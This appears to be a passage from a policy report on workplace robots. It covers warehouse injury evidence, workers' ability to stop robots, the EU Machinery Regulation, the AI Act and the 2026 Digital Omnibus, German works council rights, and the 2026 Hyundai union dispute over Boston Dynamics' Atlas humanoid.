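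Severe injuries here are those that keep people off work, such as broken bones and bad falls. Non-severe injuries are sprains, strains and repetitive-motion problems that often lead to lighter duties but no days off. Severe injuries fell because the robots took over heavy lifting and long walks. The people who remained did the same few movements faster and more often, and Burtch and colleagues attribute at least part of the rise in non-severe injuries to this pace.

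George Mason University reports that minor injuries rose especially in busy periods, such as Amazon's Prime Day sale and the winter holidays. The researchers also read thousands of online posts by Amazon workers. Those who worked with robots found the job less exhausting but described much higher targets, in some cases two to three times as many items an hour as at other sites. Some said the monotony burned them out, and others said they "zone out", a state in which a person would overlook a fault.

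At these percentages, robots reduce the total number of injuries only if more than about two-thirds were severe to begin with. A warehouse that had 50 severe and 50 minor injuries a year without robots would have 30 severe and about 89 minor ones with them, or about 119 in all. Even if the total rises, many people would accept several more minor injuries, such as strained wrists, to avoid one as severe as a broken back.

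Employers and workers can also read the same figures differently. Suppose a warehouse's staff picks twice as many items after robots arrive and has 77% more minor injuries. Minor injuries per item picked then fall by 11.5%, which a manager could present as an improvement. But each worker's risk of a minor injury per hour is still 77% higher.

Minor injuries are also cheap for the employer. In the Ohio compensation claims that Suresh and colleagues examined, the 15% of cases with more than a week off work accounted for 91% of the $8.3 million cost. A firm that watched only its insurance bill would barely notice a rise in strains. Over the 20 years, the cases with long absences fell by 61%. Unlike in the Amazon warehouses, mild cases also fell, but by less (48%).

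In the Amazon study, as in Kowalski's survey, robots could not be assigned to warehouses at random, so differences between the buildings may explain part of either figure. Greenwood and his co-authors do have direct evidence on the faster pace, which an employer can change without removing the robots. George Mason University recommends designing jobs carefully, rotating people between tasks and setting realistic targets.

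### What a right to intervene requires

A worker may be allowed to stop a robot but have good reasons not to. Suppose a packer has a target of 300 items an hour and sees that a shelf on an approaching robot is leaning. Stopping the robot and waiting for a technician takes four minutes, in which she would have packed 20 items. If the software counts those against her, she loses almost 7% of the hour's target, whereas she loses nothing if she lets the robot continue and the shelf holds. A legal right to stop work doesn't change this unless it also protects her from the consequences of falling behind.

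She also has to notice that the shelf is leaning, which is less likely if the last 10,000 shelves were fine. Then she has to know whether the lean is dangerous and which button stops that robot without halting others in the aisle. A packer who has never practised this may still be hesitating when the shelf arrives. A short drill in stopping and restarting a robot would give workers some of the hands-on practice that Bainbridge recommended.

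Workers can be left responsible for outcomes that a machine decided. Lee (2026), in *From Tool to Agent*, found this pattern in interviews with 16 workers in healthcare, finance and management. The interviews were about workplace AI in general, not robots. Some of the systems supported workers' decisions, some made decisions that workers then had to explain to the people affected, and some directed the work. In a warehouse, a packer might similarly be blamed for a late order after the software sent the shelves in the wrong sequence.

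Employers could object that workers will stop robots too often if stops carry no penalty. The cost would depend on how many people each stop affects. In the Ohio data, injuries with longer absences cost about $48,000 each. Suppose only one stop in 1,000 prevents such an injury, each stop lasts four minutes and an hour of labour costs $25. If each stop affects one worker, 1,000 stops cost about $1,700 in wages, far less than the injury. If each stop halts a line of 30 people, they cost $50,000, slightly more than the injury. This comparison leaves out lost production and the injured worker's pain.

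A small stock of finished parts between two stations therefore helps, because it lets one person stop without stopping everyone else. If the next station uses a part every 30 seconds, ten spare parts give the worker five minutes to deal with a problem. The same stock lets people vary their pace during the shift, which is the kind of control that Van Dijk's participants found a relief. The employer can also have the software pause a worker's target during a stop, and can check stations with frequent stops for faults.

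Spare parts take up floor space, and the station layout determines where they can go. OnLabor's *Amazon's approach to robotics is seriously injuring warehouse workers* quotes Thomas Kochan, an MIT industrial relations professor, who argues that firms should design the technology and the work at the same time instead of settling the technology first. Once the robots are running, an employer can still change a target in an afternoon, but finding room for ten parts at every station is much harder.

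## European law: who must set limits and who may step in

European Union law divides control over a workplace robot among several parties. The manufacturer must build limits into the machine, the employer must organise its use, and workers have rights ranging from being informed about the robot to leaving the building.

Suppose a mail-order firm near Leipzig, with 120 employees and a works council, receives an autonomous mobile robot on 25 January 2027. The robot carries shelves to the packing tables and uses trained camera software to recognise people in its way. A supervisor upstairs follows it on a screen. Separate software, trained on data from past shifts, times how long each packer takes to empty a shelf and ranks the packers.

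### The manufacturer's limits

*Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (EUR-Lex, 2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, sets the rules for the machine itself. It replaces a 2006 directive on 20 January 2027, five days before the delivery. Dealers may still sell robots that were already on the EU market by then and met the old directive. EU product law applies the cutoff to each robot separately, so if this one had been with a distributor in Hamburg since December, the firm could buy it under the old rules. An identical robot that left the factory for its first buyer on 21 January would have to meet the new rules.

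Under the new rules, the manufacturer has to assess the robot's risks, remove hazards where possible, protect people against those it can't remove and warn users about any remaining risks. Manufacturers can usually check their own compliance. An outside body has to check safety systems with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches", though it does not examine the rest of the robot.

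The Regulation's list of definitions does not include "self-evolving", so it is unclear whether the camera software belongs in this category. The manufacturer trained the software before selling the robot, and it learns nothing new in the warehouse. Its behaviour arguably evolved during training. But the Regulation requires manufacturers to consider hazards from the "intended evolution" of such behaviour after sale, which suggests that the term means machines that keep changing. The classification affects the manufacturer's costs and whether the software counts as high-risk under the EU's law on artificial intelligence.

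If the robot does count as self-evolving and works with varying levels of autonomy, its control system has to meet three further requirements:

- It must not make the robot "perform actions beyond its defined task and movement space".
- It must be able to record data on the decisions of software-based safety systems, and the data must be kept for a year.
- It must be "possible at all times to correct the machinery" so that it stays safe.

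The restriction on task and space is the same kind of limit used for factory arms. It keeps the robot out of the loading bay, even if its software has found a shorter route that way, but it does not prevent mistakes inside the permitted area, such as leaving a shelf in front of a fire exit.

The recordings could show why the robot failed to brake for someone, but the Regulation provides for them only so that the manufacturer can prove compliance when a national authority makes a reasoned request. It gives neither an injured packer nor the works council the right to see them. The same restriction applies to a log that must remain available for five years and records interventions and new versions of safety software.

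The duty to make correction possible does not specify who must be able to make the correction. Having a technician who can install a repaired program would seem to satisfy it, even if people on the warehouse floor can at most stop the robot.

Neither the robot nor its operators may change settings in a way that could create a hazard, and this also applies to changes that result from the robot's learning. The employer has more freedom to make changes but also more responsibility for them. For example, if the employer fits a taller rack that the manufacturer did not plan for, and the robot then needs extra protection against tipping over, this is a "substantial modification" and the employer takes on the manufacturer's legal duties for the change.

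Manufacturers usually show that they comply by following harmonised standards, which are European standards that the Commission has accepted for this purpose. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2026) advised in May that until such standards are published, manufacturers should base their risk assessments on current technical standards, such as ISO's, and consider the state of science and technology to avoid liability. A start-up with one product may have to pay a consultant to find out what the authorities will accept, whereas a large robot maker has a department for this.

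### What the supervisor upstairs may do

The Machinery Regulation defines autonomous mobile machinery as mobile machinery that can perform its essential safety functions without an operator's constant involvement. Where relevant, such a machine must have a supervisory function that lets someone receive information and give a few orders remotely. The supervisor may stop the robot, start it, or move it to a safe position and a safe state. The robot must not be able to operate while this function is switched off.

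These orders don't include choosing a new destination or steering the robot around a pallet. A person who guides a machine by remote control is legally a driver, and other rules apply. For example, a remotely driven machine must stop automatically if the driver loses control or if it detects no valid signal within a set time. A firm that wants one employee to watch a fleet and steer robots out of trouble, as the delivery firms do, therefore needs robots designed for both supervision and remote driving.

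The supervisor must have a complete and accurate view of what the robot is doing, and the system must alert the supervisor when something dangerous or unforeseen needs attention. The robot may respond to the supervisor's commands only when the supervisor can see its movement and working area, directly or on a screen, and its protective devices work. This is sensible for starting the robot, since someone may be beside it. Read literally, the condition also covers stopping, so a supervisor whose screen had gone blank could not stop the robot remotely. However, the robot's control system must perform the safety functions by itself, so the robot depends less on the supervisor than this suggests.

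The Regulation describes supervision as "non permanent" and requires manufacturers to avoid monitoring that needs long concentration. This fits Bainbridge's warning about people who watch screens on which little happens. But the Regulation does not limit how many robots one person may supervise, so an employer can assign one supervisor 5 robots or 50. A supervisor with too many robots may not have time to look at each one, even if the view of each is perfect.

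The Regulation requires an emergency stop on most machines but exempts the travelling function of mobile machines. The robot beside the packer therefore needs an emergency stop for its shelf lift but not for its driving. When driving, it must stay in an enclosed zone with guards or protective devices, or carry devices that detect people, animals and obstacles, or both if the risk assessment calls for it. The exemption matters little in practice, because manufacturers of warehouse robots normally fit a button that also stops the wheels. It does show that the drafters relied mainly on the robot to detect people, with a manual stop as secondary protection.

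Under the annex, manufacturers should also take account of principles for designing work around the machine, such as not letting the machine set the pace and having autonomous machines communicate what they are about to do and why. In the tile-laying experiment, people reported less strain when they led the robot, which supports the advice on pace. The manufacturer can build a robot that is able to wait for the packer, but the employer decides whether to use that setting.

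### When a robot's AI counts as high-risk

The EU's AI Act sets its strictest rules for AI systems it classes as high-risk. Under Article 6, AI is high-risk if it is either a machine's safety component or the machine itself, and product law requires an outside body to assess it. AI can also be high-risk because it is used for a purpose the Act lists, such as evaluating workers' performance or allocating tasks according to their behaviour or personal traits.

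Of the Leipzig firm's three kinds of software, the route planner is unlikely to be a safety component. It only makes the robot faster, and if it chooses a bad aisle, the separate safety system still stops the robot for people. The camera software is clearly a safety component, because a failure to recognise someone could injure that person, but it is high-risk only if an outside body has to assess it. The ranking software is high-risk because it evaluates workers, even though it cannot physically hurt anyone.

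Article 14 requires high-risk systems to be designed so that people can oversee them. Those people must be able to understand a system's limits, notice when it behaves oddly, override its results and stop it in a safe state. The design must also help them stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on what a machine suggests. Awareness may not be enough, since the students who thought a robot had already checked their circuit boards missed more defects, even though they felt responsible for the result.

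Article 26 applies to organisations that use high-risk AI, such as employers. They must follow the provider's instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. They must also monitor the system, stop using it if it may present a serious risk, and keep its automatic records for at least six months. Under Article 26(7), employers must inform the affected workers and their representatives before using such a system at work.

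The word "authority" matters most here, because a trained supervisor who has to ask a manager before halting a robot lacks the power to oversee it. But neither article will apply when the robot arrives in January 2027, and they may never apply directly to the robot itself.

### What the 2026 Omnibus changed

The reason is the Digital Omnibus on AI, a law that amended the AI Act and the Machinery Regulation and entered into force on 27 July 2026. The Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reprints the official text. The European Parliament's *Text adopted by Parliament, 1st reading/single reading* (2026) records 423 votes for the law, 57 against and 174 abstentions.

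The Omnibus postponed the rules for high-risk AI. The rules for listed uses, such as the ranking software, now apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026, and those for AI in regulated products apply from 2 August 2028 instead of 2 August 2027. Lawmakers' stated reason was that technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

The Omnibus also moved machinery to the part of the AI Act that covers products regulated by sector-specific law. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows which provisions of the Act still apply to AI that is high-risk through machinery law: Article 6(1), which classifies it, Article 60a on testing in real conditions, and Articles 102 to 112, mostly amendments to other laws and transitional rules. Articles 14 and 26 are not among them. This benefits manufacturers, who, according to Eurogip's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230*,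 will in principle not need a separate assessment under the AI Act.

The European Commission must now add requirements to the Machinery Regulation that reflect the AI Act's design rules, including human oversight, and its rules on quality management, logs, monitoring after sale and reporting serious incidents. These requirements must apply by 2 August 2028. industriAll Europe, a federation of industrial trade unions, warns that taking machinery out of the automatic high-risk classification could weaken workers' protection and leave some high-impact uses outside stricter oversight.

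That warning seems too strong for manufacturers. The Commission has to provide protection consistent with the AI Act, and a robot maker might find one clear set of rules easier to follow than two overlapping ones. The warning is better founded for employers, because Article 26 is not among the provisions that the Commission must carry over. By late 2028, a manufacturer may have to build a robot that a trained person can oversee, while no AI rule requires the firm that buys it to provide such a person. That duty would fit awkwardly in the Machinery Regulation, which deals with those who make and sell machines, but lawmakers could have kept Article 26 in force for employers when they moved the rest.

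The AI Act covers the ranking software because of how it is used, so Article 26 still applies to it from December 2027. But the Omnibus exempts systems already on the market by then until their design changes significantly. The exemption also covers later copies of the same model, so the firm could install the unchanged software in a second warehouse in 2029 without having to tell the packers there under Article 26(7). Software rarely stays unchanged for two years, so how long the exemption lasts will depend largely on whether authorities treat retraining on new data as a significant change.

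One AI Act duty already applies to the firm in January 2027. It has to take measures to support the AI literacy of staff who work with AI systems. The Omnibus softened this duty too, so employers no longer need to ensure any particular level of knowledge. A short introduction to the robot might be enough to comply, even without practice in stopping it.

### Being told, being asked and being able to refuse

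Because little of the AI Act applies to the firm, the packers' influence over the robot comes mainly from older labour law. That law has three levels, which people often call "involvement" without distinguishing between them.

| Level | What the employer must do | If the workers' side objects | Example in the Leipzig warehouse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information | Provide the facts | The employer may go ahead | Notice of high-risk AI under Article 26(7), once it applies |
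| Consultation | Provide the facts, discuss them and consider the reply | The employer may go ahead after the discussion | The robot's effects on safety |
| Consent | Reach an agreement | The employer must wait for an agreement or a binding ruling | The software that ranks packers |

Directive 2002/14 sets the EU's minimum rules on informing and consulting employees. Each country chooses whether the rules cover companies with at least 50 employees or sites with at least 20. Employers must give employee representatives information early enough to study it, then meet them and give reasons for their response to the representatives' opinion. If a decision is likely to change the organisation of work substantially, both sides must consult with the aim of reaching an agreement, though they don't have to reach one. Twenty robots that replace the staff who push trolleys would probably count as a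 substantial change, while a single robot serving one aisle might not.

Directive 89/391, the EU's basic law on safety at work, has no such threshold, so it covers a single robot in a small firm. When employers plan and introduce new technology, they must consult workers or their representatives about how the choice of equipment affects safety and health. The packers can ask about the width of the aisle or the strain of working at the robot's pace, but the directive does not require the employer to consult them about whether the robot will lead to job losses.

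Germany's Works Constitution Act goes further. It requires the employer to tell the works council in good time about planned technical equipment and planned uses of AI in the workflow, and to provide the necessary documents. The two sides must discuss the effects early enough for the council's suggestions to influence the plan. If the council has to assess an AI system, the law treats an outside expert as necessary, so the council doesn't have to prove that it needs one, and the employer pays for the expert.

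All of that is still only information and consultation, but section 87 of the Act requires the council's consent to introduce or use technical devices designed to monitor employees' behaviour or performance. Germany's Federal Labour Court interprets "designed to" to include any device capable of such monitoring, whatever the employer intends, so the ranking software plainly qualifies. If the firm and the council cannot agree, a conciliation committee with equal numbers from each side and a neutral chair decides. Until they agree or the committee decides, the firm may not use the software, and the council can ask a court to stop it if it does.

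The council might agree to the software on condition that it reports only team averages and pauses the clock whenever someone stops the robot. The packer with the leaning shelf would then no longer lose 20 items from her hourly count by being careful.

The weakness of this right is that it depends more on the data a robot collects than on the harm it could do. The monitoring rule would require the council's consent for a small trolley that logs each packer's name and speed, but not for a heavy robot that could crush a foot but records nothing about individuals. The council has a separate right of consent over measures to prevent accidents and protect health, where safety law leaves the employer a choice of method. This would give it a say in how the firm trains packers to work near the heavy robot, for example, but not a veto over the purchase. If robots fundamentally change a larger company's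 operations, the council can negotiate over the change and force the employer to compensate those who suffer from it, but the employer still decides whether to deploy the robots.

### The right to leave and the right to act

Directive 89/391 requires employers to let workers stop work and go to a place of safety when they face serious, imminent and unavoidable danger. Employers may not penalise workers for leaving in these circumstances.

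The directive also protects people who stay to deal with the danger. If workers face serious and imminent danger to themselves or others and cannot reach their immediate superior, they must be able to take appropriate steps with the knowledge and equipment they have. They must not be disadvantaged for doing so unless they were careless or negligent. German law is more generous and removes this protection only if they took unsuitable steps intentionally or through gross negligence.

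If the robot brings a shelf that is visibly tipping towards a colleague, the packer may press the stop button, and the firm may not discipline her for the lost time. If the shelf leans just a little, it's less clear that the danger is serious and imminent, and she has only a few seconds to judge. If the robot works too fast for her, or blocks a doorway that nobody needs urgently, these rights don't help, because they cover emergencies. Most of the interventions in the earlier cases corrected ordinary mistakes.

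A packer who has never learned to stop the robot can make little use of the right to act. The directive separately requires employers to train workers when they introduce new equipment or technology, so a firm that did not train its packers when it introduced the robot could not use the supervisor upstairs as an excuse.

### Humanoids and the EESC

The same laws would apply if the Leipzig firm later bought a humanoid. The Machinery Regulation requires that a power failure not lead to a hazardous situation, which is hard to reconcile with a robot that topples when its motors lose power. But if the state of the art doesn't allow a manufacturer to meet every objective, the regulation requires it to come as close as possible. This lets a developing technology onto the market but leaves room for dispute about whether a manufacturer has come close enough.

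The European Economic and Social Committee (EESC), which advises the EU's institutions, took up this subject in *How to integrate thousands of humanoid robots in the near future* (2026). Its members come from employers' organisations, trade unions and other civil society organisations, and its opinions are not binding. When it planned the opinion, the EESC was concerned that Europe had missed many technological opportunities, but it thought Europe could still compete in humanoids and that they would be particularly useful in an ageing society. Under its brief, the opinion was to give concrete recommendations for helping European industry compete on equal terms with other continents. It was also to address legal and ethical questions and the difficulties that humanoids might create for workers.

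These aims can conflict. AK Europa, the Brussels office of Austria's Chamber of Labour, warns that industrial competition could take priority over social, ethical and labour-law concerns. It also sees a risk that Europe will depend on others for key components and standards. A European humanoid industry would reduce that dependence, but it would not by itself give workers more say over the robots they work beside.

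The committee's groups have already disagreed over AI at work. The Bulgarian Industrial Association's *EESC Employers' Group lodges counter-opinion* reports that employers voted strongly against an earlier opinion on "pro-worker AI". In their counter-opinion, they argued that the EU should use AI's full potential for productivity and well-being under existing law. The counter-opinion lost by 136 votes to 112, with 11 abstentions, but about 43% of those voting supported it, which was enough to have it appended to the opinion.

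The groups have more common ground than that vote suggests. An EESC opinion on the Commission's strategy for spreading AI asked for both less administrative burden and workers' involvement, according to CADE's *EESC supports Commission’s Apply AI Strategy to accelerate AI use in Europe*. Robohub's *Artificial intelligence* describes an older opinion that called for a "human in command" approach, in which people decide whether, when and how to use AI. Few employers would object to that wording, but the groups disagree about which people should decide, since the phrase also covers a manager who orders a robot against the packers' wishes.

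### Too many duties or too little power

The employers' complaint about burden is strongest for manufacturers. In early 2027, a small robot maker must work out whether its camera software is "self-evolving" and may have to pay an outside body to assess it, while some standards are still missing. Further AI requirements will follow by August 2028. If this work and expense keep a careful small maker out of the market, the warehouse may end up with an older robot that detects people less reliably.

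The complaint is weaker for the firm that uses the robot. Under the AI Act, its only general duty on delivery day is to support its staff's AI literacy. Labour law burdens it more, mainly through delay. Suppose the robot saves eight hours of work a day at €25 an hour, and a dispute over the ranking software keeps it idle for three months, or 65 working days. The delay would cost €13,000 for one robot and €650,000 for a fleet of 50, enough to put real pressure on the employer. But the firm could avoid much of this loss by starting talks when it orders the robots or, if the software allows it, by running them with the ranking function disabled until the talks end.

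industriAll Europe wants workers involved from the design stage onwards and able to keep meaningful control over decisions that affect their work. European law gives the Leipzig packers a real say over software that watches them and protects them in an emergency. It gives them little power over a robot that is merely in the way. If the robot parks across a packing table, the supervisor may move it, provided the supervisor notices and can see the area, while the packer has to wait.

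A government could not simply order manufacturers to add a button that sends the robot to a waiting place. Under the Machinery Regulation, member states may not keep compliant machines off the market, and their worker protection rules must not require changes to those machines that are incompatible with the Regulation. They could still require employers to name someone on the floor with the authority to halt and move the robot, if its design allows this. Employers can also ask the manufacturer for the button. Asking before ordering is cheapest, and German law already entitles the works council to discuss the plans at that stage.

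## Hyundai Motor: a union's demand for a say over humanoid robots

German law lets a works council discuss a robot before the employer orders it. In 2026 the roughly 40,000-member union at Hyundai Motor, South Korea's largest carmaker, went further and demanded that no humanoid enter the workplace without its agreement. Hyundai plans to use its first humanoids abroad, so the dispute was about the decision to deploy them, not anything a robot had done.

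Unlike most firms that buy robots, Hyundai belongs to the same group as the maker. Its parent, Hyundai Motor Group, owns Boston Dynamics, the American company that developed the humanoid robot Atlas. Hyundai can therefore ask Boston Dynamics to change the robot's built-in limits, which a warehouse firm would largely have to accept. In principle, Hyundai's union could bargain over the robot's design as well as its introduction.

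### From a trade fair to a strike vote

Hyundai Motor Group showed the production version of Atlas at the Consumer Electronics Show in Las Vegas in January 2026. Atlas is due to start work at the group's plant in the US state of Georgia in 2028, sorting parts into the order the assembly line needs them. The company believes robots will be able to assemble components by 2030, according to Carscoops' *Hyundai Settles With Striking Workers Worried Robots Will Take Their Jobs*. Herald Business' *Hyundai Motor's 8th wage talks* reports that the group wants to be able to build 30,000 robots a year in the United States by 2028 and to put more than 25,000, including Atlas, into Hyundai and Kia plants.

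Investors liked the plan, and Hyundai's shares rose to record highs. On 22 January, the union warned of "employment shocks" in a letter to members and said that without an agreement, "not a single robot using new technology will be allowed to enter the workplace" (Reuters translation, in ARY News, *Hyundai Motor's Korean union warns of humanoid robot plan*, 2026). President Lee Jae-myung responded that nobody could avoid the "giant cart" rolling towards them.

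The union later said it was only requesting the discussions that its collective agreement already provided for, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Robot adoption to see rough road ahead* (2026). Such discussions would give it much less power than a right to approve robots. Seo reported in *'경영상 결정' 단체교섭 무더기 신청* that by mid-March, however, the unions at Hyundai and Kia were calling on the company to scrap the Atlas plan and halt all automation that came without job security. The Korean Metal Workers' Union, to which both belong, was asking employers only for notice before they introduced AI and, if the union requested one, a joint assessment of its effects on jobs and working conditions.

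The annual pay talks began on 6 May. At the eighth round, in June, the union asked for joint discussions on job insecurity and a commitment not to use AI to replace workers. The company answered that existing laws on personal data and AI gave enough protection, and that it was too early to predict the effect on employment.

On 24 June the members voted to authorise a strike. *Hyundai robot strike* (Stan, 2026) reports that 92% of the union's 39,668 members voted in favour, while *Hyundai Motor union set to leverage strike against Atlas robot deployment* (Lee, 2026) reports more than 86% of all members. The two figures are consistent if 92% is the share of votes cast and about 94% of members voted. The next day a state mediation committee ended its efforts, which gave the union the legal right to strike.

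### Sixty hours of strikes

The union stopped work for two hours a day from 13 to 15 July and struck repeatedly in the following weeks, according to a Yonhap news agency report in Segye Ilbo's *현대차 2026년 임협 잠정합의* (2026). On 21 August it held an eight-hour strike, its first full-day strike in ten years. The strikes totalled 60 hours per shift, and because the day and evening shifts struck separately, the production lines stopped for 120 hours.

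It is unclear how much of the July strike was about robots. *Hyundai Motor workers stage first-ever strike over introduction of humanoid robot* (Yoo, 2026) called it the first in the car industry over a humanoid. Yonhap's account instead lists bonuses, the retirement age and the treatment of dismissed members as the points of conflict. The Asia Business Daily's *Will Hyundai Motor's Labor Union Be Able to Strike* also described the demands at the time of the strike vote as the familiar ones about pay. The union had struck in 2025 too, before robots became part of the dispute, so robots were probably one grievance among several.

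Estimates of the lost sales also differ. The Korea Times' *Hyundai Motor wage deal clears hurdle for new vehicle production* (2026) gives more than 1 trillion won (about $720 million) without explaining the figure. Industry estimates put the loss at over 2.3 trillion won, the total selling price of 55,200 unbuilt vehicles. That is about 42 million won ($30,000) per vehicle, a believable price for a car. If the lower figure covered the same vehicles, each would have sold for only about $13,000. The higher estimate is therefore the better one for the whole dispute, though Hyundai may recover some of the sales by building the cars later.

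### What the union asked for and what it got

The two sides reached a tentative agreement on 25 August. The table compares its terms with the union's demands, as Korea JoongAng Daily and Reuters reported them.

| What the union asked for | What the agreement provides |
|---|---|
| No robot without the union's agreement | The company shares its progress on new businesses and technologies, and both sides respond jointly to changes in the industry |
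| Guaranteed employment and working conditions in connection with AI | Talks about employment when the company rolls out new businesses |
| No use of AI to replace workers | 500 new technical workers, 200 of them in late 2027 and 300 in 2028 |
| A fixed monthly salary, whatever the hours worked | Longer-term discussions |
| A bonus of 30% of last year's net profit | 400% of monthly base pay, 12.7 million won and 15 shares |

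The union did better on money than on robots. It estimates the package at 40.84 million won per member this year, or about $30,000. Hyundai also agreed to drop ten claims for damages and asset freezes against the union, worth 21.17 billion won.

The union gained information and talks about robots but no right to refuse them. *Hyundai Motor's union reaches tentative wage deal, averting more strikes*, a Straits Times article carrying the account of Reuters, which saw the text, mentions talks on employment only for "new businesses". A humanoid that takes over a job on an existing car line is a new technology but hardly a new business. The short English summary may omit some detail, but if the Korean text is as narrow, Hyundai could inform the union about such a robot without having to discuss jobs.

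The 500 new workers equal about 1.3% of the membership. Kwon and Hwang (2026), in *로봇 공장 만든다면서 생산직 500명 채용*, report an interpretation of the deal that the two sides traded the pace of automation against job security. That seems generous to both, since none of the reported terms slows automation or guarantees anyone's job. The hiring is still a concession, because Hyundai is about to rebuild one of its plants and a further production line, and must already find new places for many of its existing workers.

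Members approved the deal on 31 August. Of the union's 39,638 members, 31,166 voted, and 61.5% of those votes were in favour, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Hyundai Motor union approves wage deal*. (The Korea Times' *Hyundai Motor, labor union tentatively reach wage deal* (2026) mistakenly gives the membership as 400,000.) About 19,200 people, just under half the membership, voted for the settlement, whereas roughly 34,000 had voted for a strike in June. The vote is weak evidence of what members thought of the robot terms, because they could only accept or reject the whole package.

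Kia reached a tentative agreement on 25 August, and its union signed it on 31 August after a members' vote. A separate accord commits Kia and the union to respond jointly to changes in the industry and to try to turn greater competitiveness into job security (Hong, 2026, *현대차·기아, 임단협 잠정합의*). Like Hyundai's, the accord leaves the decision on robots to the company.

### Whether the union could block a robot

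The new deal adds to Hyundai's existing collective agreement with its union. According to Korea JoongAng Daily, that agreement requires the company to notify the union as soon as it plans to introduce new machines or technology. The company must then form a job security committee with the union to deliberate and resolve the matter. A labour lawyer who spoke anonymously told the newspaper that robots probably fall under this clause, and that the union could effectively block them because the clause requires a resolution.

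The wording quoted in Segye Ilbo's *로봇 투입도 단체교섭* is narrower. It requires notice and a committee for redeployment, retraining and related matters that arise from managerial or technical circumstances. The committee might therefore have to agree only on what happens to the workers, and the company could decide by itself whether to use the robot. The two decisions are hard to separate in practice, because a robot can't take over a job until the company has settled where the person who does it will go. Neither newspaper mentions a way to break a deadlock, such as a neutral chair with a casting vote. Financial News' *Robots Are Taking Our Overtime Pay* (2026) reported that by mid-July Hyundai had made no decision to use humanoids in Korea, so the clause hasn't been tested on one.

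A second source of power is the "Yellow Envelope" law, an amendment to South Korea's trade union act. The National Assembly passed it on 24 August 2025, according to Yoon & Yang's *National Assembly Passes "Yellow Envelope Act"* (2025), and it took effect on 10 March 2026. It limits the damages that employers can claim from unions over strikes. It also widens what unions may lawfully strike over, and two of the new grounds that Shin & Kim's *개정 '노란봉투법' 시행령 및 고용노동부 해석지침이 확정되었습니다* (2026) lists matter for robots:

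- A union may strike over a business decision that affects working conditions.
- It may strike if the employer clearly breaches the collective agreement.

The second ground strengthens the committee clause. If Hyundai brought Atlas into a Korean plant without forming the committee, the union could argue that this was a clear breach and strike lawfully.

The first ground has caused more disagreement, because almost any business decision might affect working conditions. The labour ministry tried to clarify the law in February and issued a more detailed guideline on 3 September, nine days after the Hyundai deal. An official said that public concern about Atlas was one reason for the added detail. *AI 도입, 노조와 어디까지 교섭해야 하나*, by the lawyer Kim (2026), explains that under the guideline an employer doesn't have to bargain over the decision to introduce AI or robots, so a union can't insist on talks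 about keeping robots out of a factory. The duty to bargain begins once a change in working conditions is objectively foreseeable, for example when the company is drawing up a plan to redeploy staff or move from three shifts to two. The union can then bargain about redeployment, job security, working hours and safety measures.

Park Ji-soon, a law professor at Korea University, doubts that this division will hold during a long strike. In Segye Ilbo's *로봇 투입 등 지침 마련*, he predicts that if Hyundai introduced Atlas and the union struck against redundancies, the company would eventually delay the robots or give them up. The union would formally be bargaining over jobs but would in effect decide whether the company used the robots. The Korean Confederation of Trade Unions, one of the country's two main union federations, complains by contrast that under the guideline, workers can do nothing until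 a company has settled the details of its restructuring.

The guideline doesn't bind the courts, so a judge could still side with either of them. On present evidence, the law doesn't give the union a veto, which would let it stop the project simply by refusing. The union can strike, but its members lose wages every day they are out, and the company can wait for them to give up. Only the committee clause might amount to a veto, if a court read it as the anonymous lawyer does.

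Robots could also weaken strikes. South Korean law prohibits employers from hiring substitutes or outsourcing work during a lawful strike, but the attorney Lee Kwang-sun told Korea JoongAng Daily that using robots in place of strikers, or running existing robots for longer, may not count as illegal replacement. If robots had kept a third of Hyundai's production going this summer, lost sales would have fallen from 2.3 trillion won to about 1.5 trillion, while the strikers would have lost just as much pay. Robots that only sort parts could not have kept production going, because cars also need assembling. But if Atlas can assemble components by 2030, the union may have less power to bargain over the later robots than over the first ones.

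### Who knows about the plan

Under the guideline, workers must show that a change to their jobs is foreseeable, but the company holds the plans that would show it. Seoul Shinmun's *AI 도입은 파업대상 아니라는데* (2026) reported at the end of September that employers have no duty to tell workers how AI will affect their working conditions. Workers told the newspaper that a strike would be pointless once the machines were in place and the work had changed.

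This makes Hyundai's promise to share its progress more useful than it first appears. If the company had to disclose a plan to redeploy 200 people in a parts-sorting area, the union would have the evidence it needs to demand talks. The promise's value depends largely on what Hyundai counts as progress. A staffing plan for a particular line would help the union far more than a slide showing how many robots the group has built. The reported terms don't specify which documents the company must share, or how long before a decision it must share them. According to Seoul Shinmun, no other company had yet copied the arrangement.

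An official at the Korea Labor Institute told the newspaper that the government should consider legally requiring employers to reach an agreement with workers before introducing AI. That would give workers in firms without a strong union some of what Hyundai's union demanded, but it could also delay useful changes. Jang Young-jae, an engineering professor at the Korean university KAIST, told Segye Ilbo that firms facing strong resistance might design their next plants to run without people. Ahn Jong-ki of Korea University nevertheless hopes the new law can bring companies, workers and the state to plan the change together, according to The Korea Times' *'Yellow envelope law' meets age of robot workers* (2026).

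### The company's costs and the workers' jobs

Hyundai argues that it needs robots to stay competitive. Its operating profit fell 25.8% in the first half of 2026, its exports to the United States face a 15% tariff, and Chinese carmakers are growing quickly. The group also says Atlas can take over risky or monotonous tasks. In the August deal, the union accepted that technologies such as robotics were essential to the company's future.

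Humanoids are attractive because they could cost less than workers over time. Industry estimates reported in Asia Today's *'아틀라스' 생산라인 공습* put the price of a humanoid at about 200 million won (roughly $140,000) and its running costs at 14 to 15 million won a year. A Hyundai worker costs about 130 million won a year, according to The Korea Times.

The saving depends on how fast the robot works and how much help it needs. Suppose it lasts five years, runs 20 hours each working day and works half as fast as a person. It would then do the work of 1.25 people, worth about 162 million won a year, and cost about 54 million won a year. That leaves 108 million won to pay attendants. Keeping one attendant on duty for all 20 hours takes two and a half workers, who cost 325 million won a year, so Hyundai would break even only if each attendant looked after about three robots. If the robot worked as fast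 as a person, little more than one robot per attendant would be enough. All of these figures are rough guesses, because Atlas has not yet started its first job in Georgia.

The union uses similar numbers to argue the opposite. In its January newsletter, quoted in Kyunghyang Shinmun's *'아틀라스' 환호만 할 일일까* (2026), it calculated that staffing one position around the clock takes three workers at 100 million won each, while a robot needs only maintenance after purchase. The union considers this a good pretext for owners who want to maximise profit. It leaves out the attendants and assumes that the robot keeps up with a person, but Hyundai would be unlikely to plan for 25,000 robots if it expected them to save no labour.

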